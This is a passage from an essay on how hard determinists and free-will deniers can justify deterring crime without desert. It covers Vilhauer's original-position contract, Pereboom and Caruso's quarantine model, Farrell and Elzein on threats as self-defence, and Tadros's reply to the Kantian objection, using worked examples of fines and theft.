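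Hard determinists can also escape the demand to compensate prisoners by becoming utilitarians, who judge policies only by how much good they do overall. On that view society owes a prisoner no compensation unless paying it does some good. Smilansky thinks this would betray the insight that first made them doubt punishment, that it is unjust to make people suffer when they don't deserve it. In *Deontology and Deterrence for Free Will Deniers*, Vilhauer reports the philosopher Neil Levy's reply that many objections to utilitarianism depend on ideas of desert, so people who give up desert have less reason to resist utilitarianism.

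Greene and Cohen take roughly this approach, which leaves the threat of punishment at full strength. Critics worry that it could justify excessive punishment, since executing people for illegal parking would presumably reduce illegal parking. Greene and Cohen answer that such a law would make society less happy overall, because everyone would fear being executed because of a clerical error. They would also excuse people whom the law can't deter, though Hart's objection to Bentham applies to their view too.

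### If nobody takes the blame

Smilansky also worries about what he calls the "Present Danger of the Future Retrospective Excuse". He thinks people will try less hard to resist temptation if they know that nobody will blame them afterwards, whatever they do.

Carl would still have to pay the £200 fine even if the court thought he was blameless. But the evidence on sentencing suggests that shame may deter people more than the formal penalty does, so a society that stopped blaming thieves might lose a good part of its power to deter them.

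Some of the stigma would probably survive. An employer who thinks nobody deserves anything still won't want a thief handling the cash. Derk Pereboom would keep a kind of blame that consists of protesting what someone has done, and many people would find that unpleasant to face. The experiments in which people read arguments against free will can't show how much shame would remain, because the participants still lived in a society that blames people for what they do.

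### A contract among future prisoners

Benjamin Vilhauer looks for a limit on compensation that prisoners would accept. He borrows a method from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that fair rules are the ones people would choose if they didn't know their place in society. In his earlier paper, Vilhauer asks what people would choose if each thought they were equally likely to be a prisoner or a potential victim of crime. Vilhauer (2024), in *Free Will Denial, Punishment, and Original Position Deliberation*, makes the test harder by supposing that they all expect to be convicted.

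He argues that they would still agree to some punishment. Without it, crime might grow until society collapsed into what Hobbes called a war of all against all, and a decent prison would be better than that. They would reject the death penalty because it is no better than collapse. They would accept fines proportional to wealth for non-violent crime, and prison for violent crime, as long as prisoners had education, meaningful work, good healthcare and regular visits.

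This gives Vilhauer an answer to the argument about funishment. People who expected to go to prison would want it to be comfortable, but not so comfortable that it became a reward and hastened the collapse. They would therefore allow just enough deterrence to stop prison from tempting people to offend. If research showed that comfort had no effect on crime, prisons could be as pleasant as anybody liked. Prison also only has to be worse than life outside, and Vilhauer's contract requires heavy spending on jobs, schools and voluntary therapy for people at risk of offending. As their lives outside improved, prisons could improve too.

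The threat that remains may be quite weak. Making sure that prison isn't a reward is much easier than making it frightening. If society paid the robber in the table £29,000, prison would still leave him £1,000 worse off, so it would give him no incentive to offend. But his expected penalty would be only £100, far too little to deter a £1,000 robbery.

Vilhauer also requires enough deterrence to prevent collapse, which might take more. But countries can have much more crime than they need to without collapsing. The American murder rate was about 60% higher in 2020 than in 2025, and society did not collapse in 2020. It is hard to see why people who cared only about avoiding collapse, and who expected to be the prisoners, would accept harsher prisons to achieve such a drop. Vilhauer acknowledges that a contract that also counted potential victims' interests might justify stricter punishment.

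His earlier version is weaker against theft. The people making that contract would rather have thieves compensate their victims than go to prison. If compensation means only that Carl pays the shop £50 when it catches him, he can never end up worse off by stealing, and with a 10% chance of being caught he expects to gain £45. The later version's fines avoid this problem if they exceed the thief's gain by enough to offset his chance of getting away.

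### Quarantine for dangerous people

Pereboom and Gregg Caruso start from the fact that governments may quarantine people with dangerous diseases, even though those people have done nothing to deserve it. Pereboom (2021) argues in *Crime, Protection, and Compassion* that the right of self-defence justifies both quarantine and confining violent people who are still dangerous, but doesn't allow the state to do them more harm than protection requires. Caruso adds a public health programme that focuses mainly on the causes of crime, such as poverty, homelessness and child abuse, so that fewer people have to be confined.

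The state shouldn't keep such confinement secret, and people who know about it will want to avoid it. Pereboom calls this effect "free general deterrence", because the state gets it as a by-product of confinement that is already justified. According to Vilhauer, Caruso still thinks this is the only kind of general deterrence we should endorse.

Coyne, who agrees with Caruso about free will, doubts that it is enough. In a 2020 post on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, he asks what would stop people from cheating on their taxes or running red lights. Caruso's approach would still let the state take away a dangerous driver's licence to protect other road users, and drivers would dislike that as much as they do now. The state could also have employers report or deduct tax, and the Danish experiment suggests that people hardly cheat on income that employers report. It is hard to see what would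 replace the threat of a fine for the rest of the tax return.

The threat is also uneven, because confinement depends on how dangerous a person will be rather than on what he has done. A state that confined people only to contain them would have to release a man who murdered his wife but would never murder anyone else. Other husbands who thought they too would kill only once would have little to fear. But a man who is likely to attack strangers again could face confinement for life, which may frighten him more than a fixed sentence would.

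Vilhauer objects that "free deterrence" is not really free. He imagines an incurable, highly contagious disease that makes people so excited about philosophy that they do nothing except read it, discuss it, eat and sleep. Society would have to isolate them permanently, and would owe them a pleasant life in return. But if the quarantine were too pleasant, healthy people would catch the disease on purpose. Similarly, during the 2014 Ebola epidemic, some commentators proposed paying people a substantial sum to stay in quarantine, and a large enough payment might have tempted very poor people to expose themselves.

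Even a quarantine has to be unpleasant enough to keep people out, and the state needs a moral reason for keeping it unpleasant. A prison governor who wants only to contain violent people in comfort faces the same problem. Once he learns that his prison frightens others, he has to decide whether to make it more comfortable and lose that effect. If he leaves it as it is to deter crime, he needs to justify deterrence.

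### Fines and short sentences

Pereboom now defends some deterrence beyond what incapacitating dangerous offenders produces as a side effect. He points out that embezzlers and people who manipulate financial markets are often rich, well educated and good at calculating risks. Caruso's social programmes aren't designed for them, and Pereboom doubts that the threat of losing a professional licence would be enough to deter them.

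He therefore proposes that the state may go somewhat beyond what it needs to stop an offender from reoffending, if this deters many more people or makes deterrence much cheaper. The penalty must not prevent the offender from having a reasonably good life. That allows substantial fines and prison terms of a few months, and the prison terms could also be used for people who refuse to pay their fines.

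In one of his examples, an ankle bracelet would stop a shoplifter from stealing again. Since the police catch few shoplifters, the prospect of a bracelet wouldn't deter many others, but a fine might. A £200 fine would leave the threat to Carl as it is now, since it wouldn't ruin his life.

The limit matters more for large crimes. Suppose a banker could embezzle £1 million, which he would have to give back if caught, and could also pay a fine of up to £4 million and still live reasonably well. The largest permissible fine deters him only if he thinks the chance of discovery is above 20%. Below that, the state would have to threaten him with years in prison, which Pereboom's rule is meant to avoid, or get better at catching embezzlers.

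Pereboom's rule would also exclude long sentences whose only purpose is to frighten other people, such as many of those under California's three-strikes law. That would reduce deterrence, but probably not by much, since longer sentences seem to deter little in most studies. His rule would allow police patrols, tickets and letters, which provide most of the evidence for deterrence.

### Threats as self-defence

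Other philosophers justify the threat itself as self-defence. Pereboom describes a theory by Daniel Farrell, who argues that if you may use force to stop an attacker, you may also threaten to use it, and carry out the threat if he attacks anyway. The state can make such threats on everyone's behalf, but it may threaten only the least punishment that works. If a month in prison would deter car thieves, it may not threaten them with two years.

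Pereboom objects that by the time the state punishes somebody, the attack is over. Suppose an intruder comes to kill you, and you threaten him with a golf club. He attacks anyway but trips, and you tie him up. You would then have no right to hit him with the club. In Pereboom's view, self-defence justifies only keeping a captured offender away from the people he threatens.

But a threat that nobody carries out soon stops frightening people. Elzein (2021), in *Deterrence and Self-Defence*, argues that you become more vulnerable if attackers see that nothing happens to those who attack you. On this view, the state punishes a thief partly to protect people from the next one, and a credible threat of punishment can be as much a part of their defence as imprisoning the thief. Elzein thinks the penalties could be mild, because the evidence shows that their certainty matters more than their severity.

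Elzein finds a different weakness in the argument. Harming someone in self-defence is justified only if it is necessary. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a person who falls down a well towards you through no fault of his own, and who will crush you unless you destroy him with a ray gun. Elzein adds that you work in the well every day, that people constantly fall in, and that you have never put up a fence. She argues that societies that neglect preschool education, child protection and lead pollution are in much the same position when they say they have to punish people.

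Elzein still allows such societies to defend themselves. If violent patients keep escaping from a laboratory next door and you never shut your front door, you may still defend yourself against the hundredth, but your failure to shut it becomes more and more seriously wrong. Society can still threaten punishment, though it ought to need to do so less. Prevention and threats can also help each other. The threat that only halved thefts in Town A would have stopped them all in Town B, where the factory had raised wages.

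### Using one person to frighten others

The most common moral objection to general deterrence, which comes from the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant, is that it uses the offender as a mere means to other people's safety. When a court fines Carl to discourage other shoppers, he suffers and they benefit. The objection is especially hard to answer for people who deny desert, because they can't use Dana Nelkin's argument that if an offender deserves a punishment anyway, the state may also use it to deter others.

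Vilhauer replies that we use someone as a mere means only if they wouldn't rationally consent. Under his contract, prisoners would consent because they need everyone else to maintain a society worth living in, just as everyone else needs the threat of prison. Carl never signed such a contract, but Vilhauer answers that imaginary consent can matter. If a cult had brainwashed a friend into being content with slavery, we would be right to rescue him because he would want to be rescued if he were thinking clearly. Vilhauer admits that we should be more careful about appealing to imaginary consent to harm someone than to free him.

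Victor Tadros gives a better reply, based on what offenders owe other people. Suppose a man on a bridge has started a runaway trolley in order to kill five people, and throwing him in front of it is the only way to save them. Many people would think this permissible, perhaps because he deserves it. Tadros therefore supposes that scientists manipulated the man's brain to make him do it, so that he doesn't deserve to suffer, and still thinks throwing him is permissible. The man put the five in danger, so he has a much stronger duty to save them than a passer-by. Throwing him off the bridge does him no more harm than that duty already required him to accept. Pereboom used to think it would be wrong, but now agrees that it is permissible.

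Tadros's reply explains, without appealing to desert, why the state may fine Carl to deter others but may not fine an honest customer picked at random. However, it supports only a limited threat. Carl hasn't endangered anyone's life, and other people's thefts are mostly their own doing. At most, he has made the shop look easier to steal from. Farrell allows a victim to harm a wrongdoer just enough to cancel the extra danger the wrongdoer has created from other people. A £200 fine seems reasonable to ask of Carl for that purpose, but five years in prison does not.
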